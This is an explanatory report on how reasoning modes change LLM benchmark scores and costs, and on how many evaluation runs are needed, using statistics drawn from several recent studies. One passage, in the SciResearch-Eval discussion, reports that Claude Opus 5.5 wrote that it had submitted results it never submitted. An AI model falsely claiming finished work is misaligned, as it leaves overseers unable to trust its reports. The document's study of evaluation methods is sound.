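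Le, Goh and Tang (2026) found in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* that standard mode did better with every model they compared. The models had to identify the 159 attempts to manipulate a chatbot in a set of 929 prompts. The paper scored them by F1, which combines the share of attacks that a model catches with the share of the prompts it flags that are attacks.

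In this study, the standard mode's prompt required the model to write a draft classification, criticize it and then give a verdict. The reasoning mode added a small amount of hidden reasoning to this procedure (up to 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models, and low effort for the GPT models). The result suggests that a little hidden reasoning adds nothing when the prompt already makes the model reason in a suitable order. It doesn't show that answering immediately would have worked better.

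Small differences in F1 can come from very few prompts. GPT-5.1 in standard mode caught 125 attacks and raised three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.871. Missing one more attack would have lowered this to 0.867. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, even at temperature 0, and suggest repeating each prompt in future work. The consistent direction of the gap across models is better evidence than any single gap, although all the models judged the same 159 attacks and may have made the same mistakes.

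### Changes that accuracy misses

Two modes can have almost the same accuracy and still behave differently. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 600 customer and staff queries that it had to answer from supplied documents. It answered 81% correctly in standard mode and 82% with a reasoning budget of 5,000 tokens. With 600 queries, the 95% interval for that difference is about plus or minus 4.4 points.

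Reasoning barely changed accuracy, but it changed the wrong answers more. According to the results table, the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 8% to 3% with reasoning, and the share in which the model declined to answer rose from 11% to 15%. The 5-point fall has an interval of about plus or minus 2.6 points, so the same 600 queries are enough to distinguish it from zero. For a company that worries about invented answers, that is a noticeable difference. Violations of the instructions also fell, from 1,202 to 1,094.

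### Task type and model strength

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, with six models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The models ran at temperature 0 with a limit of 32,768 output tokens, and the paper doesn't state the number of runs. The gaps below are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Gap (points) | Tokens per answer, standard | Tokens per answer, reasoning |
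|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | +11.9 | 800 | 19,700 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | +24.5 | 915 | 13,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.7 | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | +1.6 | 2,400 | 8,900 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | −1.5 | 5,500 | 16,400 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | −6.9 | 14,000 | 26,600 |

The table omits the scores themselves because the published averages appear to contain an arithmetic error. Qwen3.5-9B is the only model with separate results for each benchmark, and its published average in each mode is ten points lower than the mean of its five scores. The error doesn't affect the gap between that model's modes because it is the same in both, but the other models' averages can't be checked.

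The two largest models gained 3.7 and 1.6 points, while two much smaller ones gained 11.9 and 24.5, so these results don't fit the idea that stronger models gain more. The gap follows the length of the standard answers more closely. Both models with large gains wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per answer in standard mode, while the Qwen models wrote thousands and reasoning didn't help them. Long standard answers probably already contain much visible reasoning, as Wang and colleagues found with an earlier Qwen model, so the reasoning mode has less to add. Six models that differ in many other ways aren't enough to prove this explanation, and there is a simpler one for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B. It used 26,600 tokens per answer in reasoning mode, so many of its answers must have come close to the limit or reached it.

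Qwen3.5-9B's small overall loss combines large effects in opposite directions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard | Reasoning | Gap, with unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 53.3% | 70.0% | +16.7 ± 24.2 |
| MATH500 (school mathematics) | 500 | 86.8% | 85.0% | −1.8 ± 4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 53.0% | 54.5% | +1.5 ± 9.8 |
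| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 167 | 35.9% | 21.6% | −14.3 ± 9.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 366 | 32.8% | 23.5% | −9.3 ± 6.5 |

The gain from reasoning in competition mathematics amounts to five problems, and its interval includes zero. The losses in programming are larger than chance would explain, but another experiment by Ning and colleagues suggests that reasoning itself was not the cause. When they gave the same model a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, half the total limit, it scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench and 35.2% on Codeforces, both higher than in standard mode. Most likely, unlimited reasoning often used up the tokens that the model needed to write its program.

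The averages also give 30 AIME problems the same weight as 500 from MATH500. One AIME problem moves a model's average by two thirds of a point, so two or three problems could produce Kimi K2.5's gain of 1.6.

In these studies, the type of task is a poor guide to the gap unless one also knows how the standard mode behaved. Reasoning helped most where the standard mode did badly and wrote little, as with Seed-OSS-36B, or failed on one particular kind of case, as Claude did on asteroids. It added little where the standard score was near 100% or the prompt already required a careful procedure. The palindrome task is the clearest case of reasoning causing harm that an output limit or unreadable answers don't seem to explain, and that harm depended on the examples in the prompt. The astronomy results and HRBench suggest opposite relationships between model strength and the size of the gap.

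### What one run per mode can settle

When both scores are near 50%, the formula used above simplifies. With one run per mode on $N$ questions, the unpaired 95% interval extends about $139/\sqrt{N}$ points on either side of the observed gap:

| Questions | Approximate interval around the gap |
|---|---|
| 30 | ± 25 points |
| 100 | ± 14 points |
| 200 | ± 10 points |
| 500 | ± 6 points |
| 1,500 | ± 3.6 points |
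| 5,000 | ± 2 points |

The intervals are narrower when the scores are closer to 0% or 100%, and usually narrower still in a paired analysis.

By this standard, single runs were enough to show that reasoning helped the three largest models on astronomical alerts. They would also be enough to show a 20-point gain on a 100-question benchmark. They can't establish a difference of one subtask out of 171, or a 3-point gap like those on BrainBench, which would take more than 2,000 questions at scores near 50%. One run per mode would establish a 7-point gap with 1,500 questions but not with 200.

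These intervals cover only chance error, so they don't account for differences in conditions such as output limits. Qwen3.5-4B's loss on the astronomical alerts is more than ten standard errors from zero, but the output limit caused it.

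## Why is the reasoning mode often run fewer times, and how common is that?

Measuring a 3-point gap more precisely takes more questions or repeated runs, and both cost money. Each answer costs more in reasoning mode, often several times more, so a tester on a tight budget will be tempted to cut runs there first. That would explain a design with five standard runs and one reasoning run, but it doesn't show that such designs are common. In a small sample of published protocols, most used the same number of runs for both modes, and where the numbers differed, price sometimes didn't explain the difference well.

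### What one run costs

Providers charge one price for the tokens they receive and a higher one for the tokens the model generates, including its reasoning. Suppose a tester runs a benchmark of $N$ questions $K$ times. If each question takes $x$ input tokens and $y$ output tokens on average, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, then

$$\text{cost}=N\times K\times(x\,p_{\text{in}}+y\,p_{\text{out}}).$$

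As an example, Claude Opus 5, which still lets developers turn thinking off, could be run with and without reasoning on a benchmark of 200 questions. *Claude Opus 5*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes what the tests cost, lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. This example uses invented token counts of 400 for each question, 600 for a standard answer and 6,000 for an answer with reasoning.

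| | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input per question | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| Output per question | $0.015 | $0.150 |
| One run | $3.40 | $30.40 |
| Five runs | $17.00 | $152.00 |

Five standard runs and one reasoning run cost $47.40 together, while five of each cost $169. The difference is small for most companies, so cost is a weak reason to run the reasoning mode only once on a single short benchmark. It's a better reason when someone is testing dozens of models or when each task takes hundreds of steps.

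The ratio of output tokens between the modes varies a great deal. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested two open-weight models with and without thinking on sets of multi-turn conversations. Thinking multiplied Gemma-4-31B's output by 3.7, from an average of 344 tokens, and Qwen-3.6-27B's by 5.5, from 372. Most replies were limited to 1,024 tokens per turn, which held both multipliers down if the limit covered the reasoning. But Qwen's average with thinking comes to about 2,050 tokens, so either the limit didn't cover reasoning or the averages add up several turns.

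Other tests fall well outside that range. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 produced only 1.2 times as much output on the astronomical alerts, while gpt-oss-20B produced about 25 times as much on HRBench.

How much reasoning adds to the cost also depends on the length of the input. The conversations in *UniDial-EvalKit* averaged about 9,000 input tokens in either mode, which would cost 4.5 cents at Opus 5's prices. At those prices, Gemma's output would cost just under a cent without thinking and just over 3 cents with it, so producing 3.7 times as much output would raise the total cost by only 43%. On short questions, where input adds little to the cost, the same increase in output would more than triple the total.

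A tester also can't predict the cost of one answer very well, since Moon found a 600-fold spread on a single question. A total over hundreds of questions is steadier, but a few very long answers can still make up much of it.

### From expensive tokens to many tokens

When reasoning models were new, they used more tokens and charged more for each one. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives Artificial Analysis's bills from early 2025 for a group of seven benchmarks:

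| Model | Reasoning | Cost of the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | yes | $2,767 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | $1,485 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | $345 |
| o1-mini | yes | $141 |
| GPT-4o | no | $109 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | $81 |

o1 generated more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million. That is a factor of eight in tokens but 25 in cost, so o1 was also about three times as expensive per token generated. In all, Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 others, or about $430 and $30 per model. For the price of a second run of o1, it could have run GPT-4o 25 times.

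According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the per-token premium for reasoning models fell from 83 times the price of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, largely because of competition from DeepSeek-R1. A single model often has the same price per token in both modes, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet does, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* lists one blended price for both. The extra tokens used for reasoning still add up to thousands of dollars on a large set of benchmarks.

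Artificial Analysis combines its main benchmarks into Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives the cost of the whole index in April for two models at different settings, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives an average cost per task for a model released in September:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
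| Claude Opus 4.7, whole index | about $1,000 (off) | about $4,800 (maximum) | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5, whole index | about $500 (low) | about $1,200 (medium) | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, per task | $1.42 (low) | $6.24 (maximum) | 4.4 |

The most expensive models cost even more to test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the cost of one pass through the index at $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The index's contents have changed since 2025, so these totals can't be compared with the older ones to measure how much testing costs have risen.

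In August 2026, Artificial Analysis defined the published cost of running its index as excluding repeats, so it pays more than that figure when it runs any benchmark more than once.

In newer benchmarks, input accounts for much of the cost. A model that works with tools usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort read 1.68 billion tokens on the index and generated 54.3 million, a ratio of 31 to 1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the model's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on repeated input that the provider has stored. Even if every input token got that discount, the input would cost about $1,680, compared with $2,715 for the output.

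*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had AI agents measure a material's thermal properties by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the results. GPT-6 Astra wrote about six times as many tokens per task at maximum effort as at its default (19,200 versus 3,300), but cost only three times as much ($3.10 versus $1.04). About 80% of its bill at the default setting was for storing input.

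### Slow answers and failed calls

Reasoning also takes time. Artificial Analysis estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs 22.2 minutes per index task at maximum effort and 3.6 minutes at low effort. Running 1,000 such tasks one after another would take about 15 days at maximum effort and two and a half days at low effort. Testers normally send many requests at once, but providers cap the requests and tokens a customer may use per minute, and long reasoning reaches the token cap sooner.

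Some calls never produce an answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by an evaluation team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a very few problems on which a reasoning model failed every time, probably because it reasoned for too long. In Weston and colleagues' study, 11 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons at every step, timed out and were counted as misses.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes resending a failed request up to 30 times, then reviewing by hand any question that failed every time. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. A small team may settle for whatever its first attempt returned.

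Weston and colleagues also lost answers to their own limit of 600,000 input tokens per task. Each time they re-sent the conversation, all of it counted toward the limit again, including earlier reasoning, so long reasoning used up the allowance quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort reached the limit in 33 of 198 attempts and failed to submit its results, although in 16 of those it wrote that it had submitted them, or words to that effect. Weston and colleagues had to rerun the 33 attempts with twice the allowance to get more submissions, and 22 of the reruns ended in one.

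A mode that a company offers only through its website is harder to run repeatedly, even with a large budget. Someone has to paste in each question or automate a browser, and three runs of 200 questions would mean 600 separate chats. The site may also limit the number of messages per day. The tester may be unable to keep the settings constant or see how many tokens the model used.

### Benchmarks that set the count

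Despite these obstacles, Artificial Analysis doesn't set a lower count for reasoning models. Its methodology gives one number of runs for each benchmark in the index:

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 1 |
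| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 132 | 3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 1 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 1 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 |

Small benchmarks usually get more runs, which makes sense because one lucky answer changes their scores more. AA-Briefcase is an exception, with one run of 91 tasks. Each task can take up to 500 steps, and the grading is partly based on comparing models' work head to head. Two other benchmarks that Artificial Analysis scores by such comparisons, outside the index, also get one run. Cost may be the reason, although Artificial Analysis doesn't give one in its methodology. Conversely, a business-software benchmark outside the index gets three runs despite having 1,117 tasks.

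The repeats increase the number of attempts by only 21%, which is less than the table might suggest. One pass through the index covers 5,156 questions and tasks, and the full schedule has 6,252 attempts. The repeats could increase the cost by more than 21%, because some of the repeated tasks are long.

Even when both modes are run the same number of times, their settings can differ. Artificial Analysis uses a temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and 0.6 for those with it, unless the developer recommends something else. It also limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens but allows reasoning models the maximum their developers disclose.

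The FlagEval team saved money by using fewer problems rather than by running the reasoning mode fewer times. It ran reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts four times on each problem, using the settings of MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions. It kept the number of problems small partly because of "massive cost". The textual tests included 41 questions from college courses and 31 word puzzles from the *New York Times*. The team acknowledges that some of the error bars were wide because there were so few questions. They were wide for both modes.

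### Equal and unequal counts in one study

*SciResearch-Eval* used equal run counts for its main comparison but unequal ones for a later experiment on reasoning effort, so it is a useful test of whether price explains unequal run counts.

Weston and colleagues gave the agents a simulator that was sometimes too coarse or lacked some of the real physics. For instance, a sample might contain a glued joint while the simulator assumed a solid plate. Each agent could run four more heating experiments before reporting three properties, each with a range it was 95% sure contained the true value. Because the "real" sample was itself a more detailed simulation, the researchers knew the true values exactly.

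In the main comparison, nine models each had three runs of 93 tasks, or 279 attempts per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B ran without thinking and the others with it, following each provider's default. For the six models that Weston and colleagues paid for by the token, the cost ranged from $1.98 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to $388.02 for Claude Fable 5.2, but they ran the most expensive model as many times as the cheapest. Reasoning was also a poor guide to cost. Sonnet 4.5 without thinking cost $83.94, more than twice as much as Opus 5.5 with it ($36.77).

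For the experiment on effort, they changed the reasoning settings on 66 of the tasks. They compared each new setting with the three runs they already had at the default. Of the 12 new settings, three had three runs and nine had one. These are some of the results:

| Model | Setting | Runs | Coverage | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | default (medium) | 3 | 62% | $0.14 |
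| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 3 | 76% | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 1 | 97% | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 3 | 93% | $2.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 1 | 80% | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | default | 3 | 99% | $1.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | 1 | 98% | $5.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no thinking | 3 | 39% | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | thinking | 1 | 45% | $0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | no thinking | 3 | 22% | own hardware |
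| Gemma 4 31B | thinking | 1 | 21% | own hardware |

Coverage is the share of true values that fell inside the agent's ranges on the 38 tasks where the simulator lacked real physics. An agent that judged its own uncertainty well would score about 95%. More reasoning brought Opus 5.5 close to that level. It scored 93% at maximum effort, and 99% once reruns with a larger token allowance replaced the failed attempts. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma gained little or nothing from more reasoning.

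Both models had repeated runs in standard mode but only one with reasoning. Price hardly explains the difference. Two more runs of Sonnet 4.5 with thinking would have cost about $51, and Gemma ran on the team's own hardware. Other counts in the table contradict the price explanation. Fable 5.2 had one run at low effort, for $0.24 an attempt, and three at its default, which cost more than six times as much. Opus 5.5 had three runs at maximum effort, the third most expensive setting in the study.

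A setting's importance to the study explains its number of runs better than cost does. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort was the subject of the main hypothesis, which Weston and colleagues had registered in advance. Most of the settings with one run were secondary comparisons or later additions. Cost probably still played a part. By their own average costs, running every setting they paid for three times would have added about $1,690, more than 40% of it for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. They list the comparison of single runs with three-run defaults as one of the study's limitations.

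### How common are unequal counts?

This table adds those two protocols and the FlagEval tests to seven other studies that compared models or settings with different amounts of reasoning:

| Study or protocol | Runs with less reasoning | Runs with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | 25 | 25 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | 4 | 4 |
| *BrainBench* | 3, by the number of answers | 3, by the number of answers |
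| *AstroAlertBench* | 1 | 1 |
| *CTO* | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis | 1, 3 or 5, by benchmark | the same |
| Weston and colleagues, effort experiment | mostly 3 | mostly 1 |
| *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | 20 | 3 |
| *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* | set for each model | 3 for DeepSeek-R1 |
| *HRBench* | not stated | not stated |

Six of the ten papers ran both modes the same number of times, three didn't, and one gives no count. Equal counts don't always mean repeated runs, since *AstroAlertBench* and *CTO* ran each mode only once.

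These ten studies weren't chosen at random, so they can't establish how often testers run the reasoning mode fewer times. None is a launch report from a major developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and those companies may count runs differently in the tables that most readers see. The studies are enough to show that testers don't follow a general rule of repeating the standard mode and running the reasoning mode once.

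Missing or inconsistent run counts, as in *HRBench* and *BrainBench*, are a separate problem from running the reasoning mode fewer times. Kimi K2.5's small gain on *HRBench* could come from one run per mode or from the average of several, and readers can't tell which from the printed scores.

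## How much does repetition improve the estimate of one score?

Five runs of a 200-question benchmark produce 1,000 answers, but a tester learns less from them than from single answers to 1,000 different questions. Repetition averages out the noise from variation between runs, but doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. The value of extra runs therefore depends on how large each kind of noise is, and on whether the tester wants the score on these particular questions or on others like them.

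### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the $N$ questions on a benchmark are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and a model answers each question $K$ times. As before, $p_i$ is its probability of answering question $i$ correctly. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of its $K$ answers to that question that are correct. The reported score is the average of $\hat p_i$ over all $N$ questions.

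For one fixed question, a single answer scored 1 or 0 has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $K$ independent answers divides this by $K$. But some questions are easier than others, so $p_i$ also varies across the pool, and no number of answers to the same question reduces that variation. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i)=V_Q+\frac{V_R}{K},\qquad V_Q=\operatorname{Var}(p_i),\quad V_R=\operatorname{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

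Averaging over $N$ independent questions divides both parts by $N$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar A)=\frac{1}{N}\left(V_Q+\frac{V_R}{K}\right).$$

The standard error is the square root of this. $V_Q$ is the question noise and $V_R$ the run noise, each for a single question. More questions shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second. Repetition therefore helps a lot when $V_R$ is large, as it is when the model gets many questions right in only about half of its runs, but it doesn't reduce the standard error if the model gives the same result on each question in every run, because $V_R$ is then zero.

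The earlier four-question example had probabilities of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. For a large pool with those four kinds of question in equal numbers, $V_Q$ is 0.145 and $V_R$ is 0.105. They add up to 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5. In general, if $\mu$ is the true score over the whole pool,

$$V_Q+V_R=\mu(1-\mu).$$

The usual standard error for a single run, $\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$, already covers both the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from variation in the model's answers. One run is therefore enough to put a valid interval around the score on similar questions, but it can't separate the two kinds of noise, because one answer per question doesn't show whether a second answer would have matched.

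Other papers use different names for the same two quantities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes its terms from probability theory. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) names each noise after its source. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from uncertainty research.

| | Question noise | Run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | variance of the conditional mean | mean conditional variance |
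| Sida Wang | data noise | prediction noise |
| Zhou and colleagues | epistemic component | aleatoric component |

### Questions spread evenly from hopeless to certain

Miller considers the case where the probabilities $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $V_Q$ is 1/12 and $V_R$ is 1/6, so run noise makes up two thirds of the variance of a single run. Averaging $K$ runs multiplies the variance by $(1+2/K)/3$. The last column below applies this formula to a benchmark of 200 questions.

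| Runs | Variance compared with one run | 95% interval, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | ± 6.9 points |
| 2 | 67% | ± 5.7 |
| 4 | 50% | ± 4.9 |
| 6 | 44% | ± 4.6 |
| unlimited | 33% | ± 4.0 |

Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises adding runs until $V_R/K$ is much smaller than $V_Q$, because further runs then make little difference.

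Running 200 questions four times halves the variance of the score compared with running them once. One run of 400 questions would also halve it, with 400 answers instead of 800. For a fixed number of answers, new questions always reduce the variance at least as much as repeats do. Testers repeat runs because they can't easily get more questions of the same kind.

For some tests in standard mode, a tester can remove run noise without repeating the test. If the model has to give its choice in the first token of its answer, and the provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can read $p_i$ directly. In Miller's example, one pass scored this way is as precise as unlimited runs. The method doesn't work in reasoning mode, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to sample.

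### Five runs of 99 coding problems

Miller assumed the even spread in the example. Zhou and colleagues measured the real spread on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website whose automatic judge accepts or rejects each program. They gave 16 models every problem five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 judged answers. The temperature was 0.3 for most models.

They report a "variance ceiling", $1+V_R/V_Q$, which is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance. In Miller's example it would be 3. For these models the median was 1.34 with the more detailed prompt, and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. These figures leave out two models with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow it by 14% for the median model and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash,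 which had the highest ceiling.

Repetition improved the estimate so little because most problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. On average, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, so averaging the attempts made a difference only on the remaining 20%.

GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and had a ceiling of 1.29, close to the median. Its published components, 0.188 for question noise and 0.055 for run noise, give these 95% intervals:

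| Runs | Score on similar problems | Score on these 99 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 9.7 points | ± 4.6 points |
| 2 | ± 9.1 | ± 3.3 |
| 5 | ± 8.8 | ± 2.1 |
| 10 | ± 8.7 | ± 1.5 |
| unlimited | ± 8.5 | 0 |

The two columns correspond to different questions. Five runs are hardly better than one for estimating the score on similar problems. For the score on these 99 problems, only run noise matters, so the variance is $V_R/(NK)$ and five runs cut the width of the interval by more than half.

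Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. With the detailed prompt, thinking raised its score from 54.1% to 72.3%, while the ceiling fell from 1.53 to 1.41. With the shorter prompt, the ceiling rose from 1.39 to 1.42. These results don't clearly show that repetition helps one mode more than the other. The comparison is also imperfect because the output limit in thinking mode changed partway through the benchmark, which is one reason they left that mode out of their medians.

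The low ceilings may not apply to other tests. Reasoning modes often run at a temperature of 1.0, where run noise may be larger, and a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Sida Wang found that run noise usually outweighs question noise, mostly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but Wang measured the difference between two models on the same questions, which cancels out the difficulty that both models share.

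### Runs, questions and their prices

Since new questions cost money to write and check, Zhou and colleagues also derive the number of runs that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget. If a verified question costs $c_q$ and one answer costs $c_a$, the best number is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{V_R}{V_Q}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_a}}.$$

With the typical noise ratio on their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a question costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five runs are the best choice when a question costs about 88 times as much, which is plausible if an expert has to write it.

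The formula is a modest reason to run the reasoning mode fewer times. A reasoning answer cost about nine times as much as a standard one in the earlier cost example for Claude Opus 5. If the noise ratio is the same in both modes, a ninefold price divides $K^*$ by three, so a tester who should run the standard mode five times should run the reasoning mode about twice. But the formula applies only when the tester is measuring one mode alone and can spend the savings on new questions. A tester with a fixed public benchmark can't add questions, and every extra run still improves the estimate a little.

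### Why pooling the runs goes wrong

Five runs of 99 problems give 495 answers, but these are not 495 independent trials, because each problem is answered five times. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\bar A(1-\bar A)/495}$ and, for GPT-4.1, an interval of ± 4.3 points. That interval is too narrow for estimating accuracy on new problems of the same kind, and too wide for estimating the model's average score over repeated runs on these 99 problems.

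For the score on similar problems, the correct interval is ± 8.8 points, about twice as wide as the pooled interval. The five answers to one problem mostly agree, so the last four add little information about how the model would do on a different problem. Zhou and colleagues measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation, $\rho=V_Q/(V_Q+V_R)$, which is 1 if repeated answers always get the same result and 0 if all problems are equally hard. With $K$ answers per problem, pooling them as if they were independent understates the variance by a factor of $1+(K-1)\rho$. At the median $\rho$ of 0.744, this factor is about 4, so 495 pooled answers give about as much information as 124 independent ones.

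For the score on these 99 problems, the correct interval is ± 2.1 points, about half as wide as the pooled one. The pooled formula counts differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation, but every run uses the same problems. Only the model's answers can change between runs, and most of them stay the same.

Across the 14 models, the pooled interval was too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a median factor of 1.96 for the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true score for new problems 60% to 72% of the time and the score for the fixed set more than 99% of the time.

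Correct intervals also change which conclusions a ranking supports. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly drew 99 problems at random from the original 99, allowing repeats, and used the same sample for every model. For each problem drawn, they also drew five answers at random from its original five, again allowing repeats. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on their leaderboard at the 95% level.

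To avoid the pooling error for similar questions, a tester can first average the $K$ answers to each question, then treat those averages as the data:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{similar}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-\bar A)^2}.$$

For the fixed set, the standard error uses only the disagreement among answers to the same question, and it needs at least two runs:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K-1}}.$$

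Many papers instead report the standard deviation of the $K$ run scores. This also estimates the run noise in a single run's score, but much less precisely than an estimate based on the individual questions. In a simulated benchmark of 100 coin-toss questions with five runs, Sida Wang found that its variance was about 500 times that of the question-based estimate. A standard deviation from three or five run scores is therefore a very rough guide to the run noise.

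The same mistake can occur within one run if the questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. Repeated runs of a grouped benchmark need this correction too, because repeating a run adds no new questions or passages.

### Run-to-run spread on real benchmarks

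Published studies that repeat a test show roughly how much a score can vary between runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested small reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, 23 times. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) repeated a test of particle physics software five times on ten deployed models.

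| Benchmark | Questions | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPToolBench | 28 | 5 | 1.3 (average of ten models) |
| AIME 2024, R1-Distill-1.5B | 30 | 10 | 4.8 |
| AMC 2023, R1-Distill-1.5B | 40 | 10 | 3.9 |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 23 | 5.4 |
| MATH500, R1-Distill-1.5B | 500 | 3 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

Scores usually vary more between runs on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and two lucky answers raise the score by nearly 7. *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports the same pattern over eight runs, with a standard deviation below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on its other benchmarks.

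How much a score varies between runs depends on more than the benchmark's size. HEPToolBench is the smallest benchmark in the table, yet its scores barely changed between runs. Of 280 combinations of model and task, 82.5% had the same pass or fail result in all five runs. Stable scores don't make its 28 tasks a good sample of everything a physicist might ask a model to do.

LiveMCPBench shows the reverse, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8% although nothing changed between runs. If the 95 tasks vary independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}$, where $\mu$ is the mean score and $N$ is the number of tasks. That limit is 4.7 points here, and it applies only if every task is equally hard. The observed standard deviation is 5.4 points. With 23 runs, an excess of that size could be chance, but tasks normally differ in difficulty, which lowers the limit,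 so something probably shifted whole runs up or down together. Part of the variation comes from the scoring, in which a language model writes new criteria for each task in every run and then judges the result. Repeating only the agent's work and keeping one set of judgments would miss that part.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks as small as AIME. In their results, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. These figures suggest that ten runs narrow the 95% interval for the score on those 30 problems from about ± 9 points to ± 3. The interval for similar competition problems narrows only from about ± 16 points to ± 13 or 14, because run noise is only about a third of the variance of a single run. The advice is sound for someone who wants a stable AIME 2024 score, but 30 problems are too few for a precise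 test of mathematical ability, even with repeated runs.

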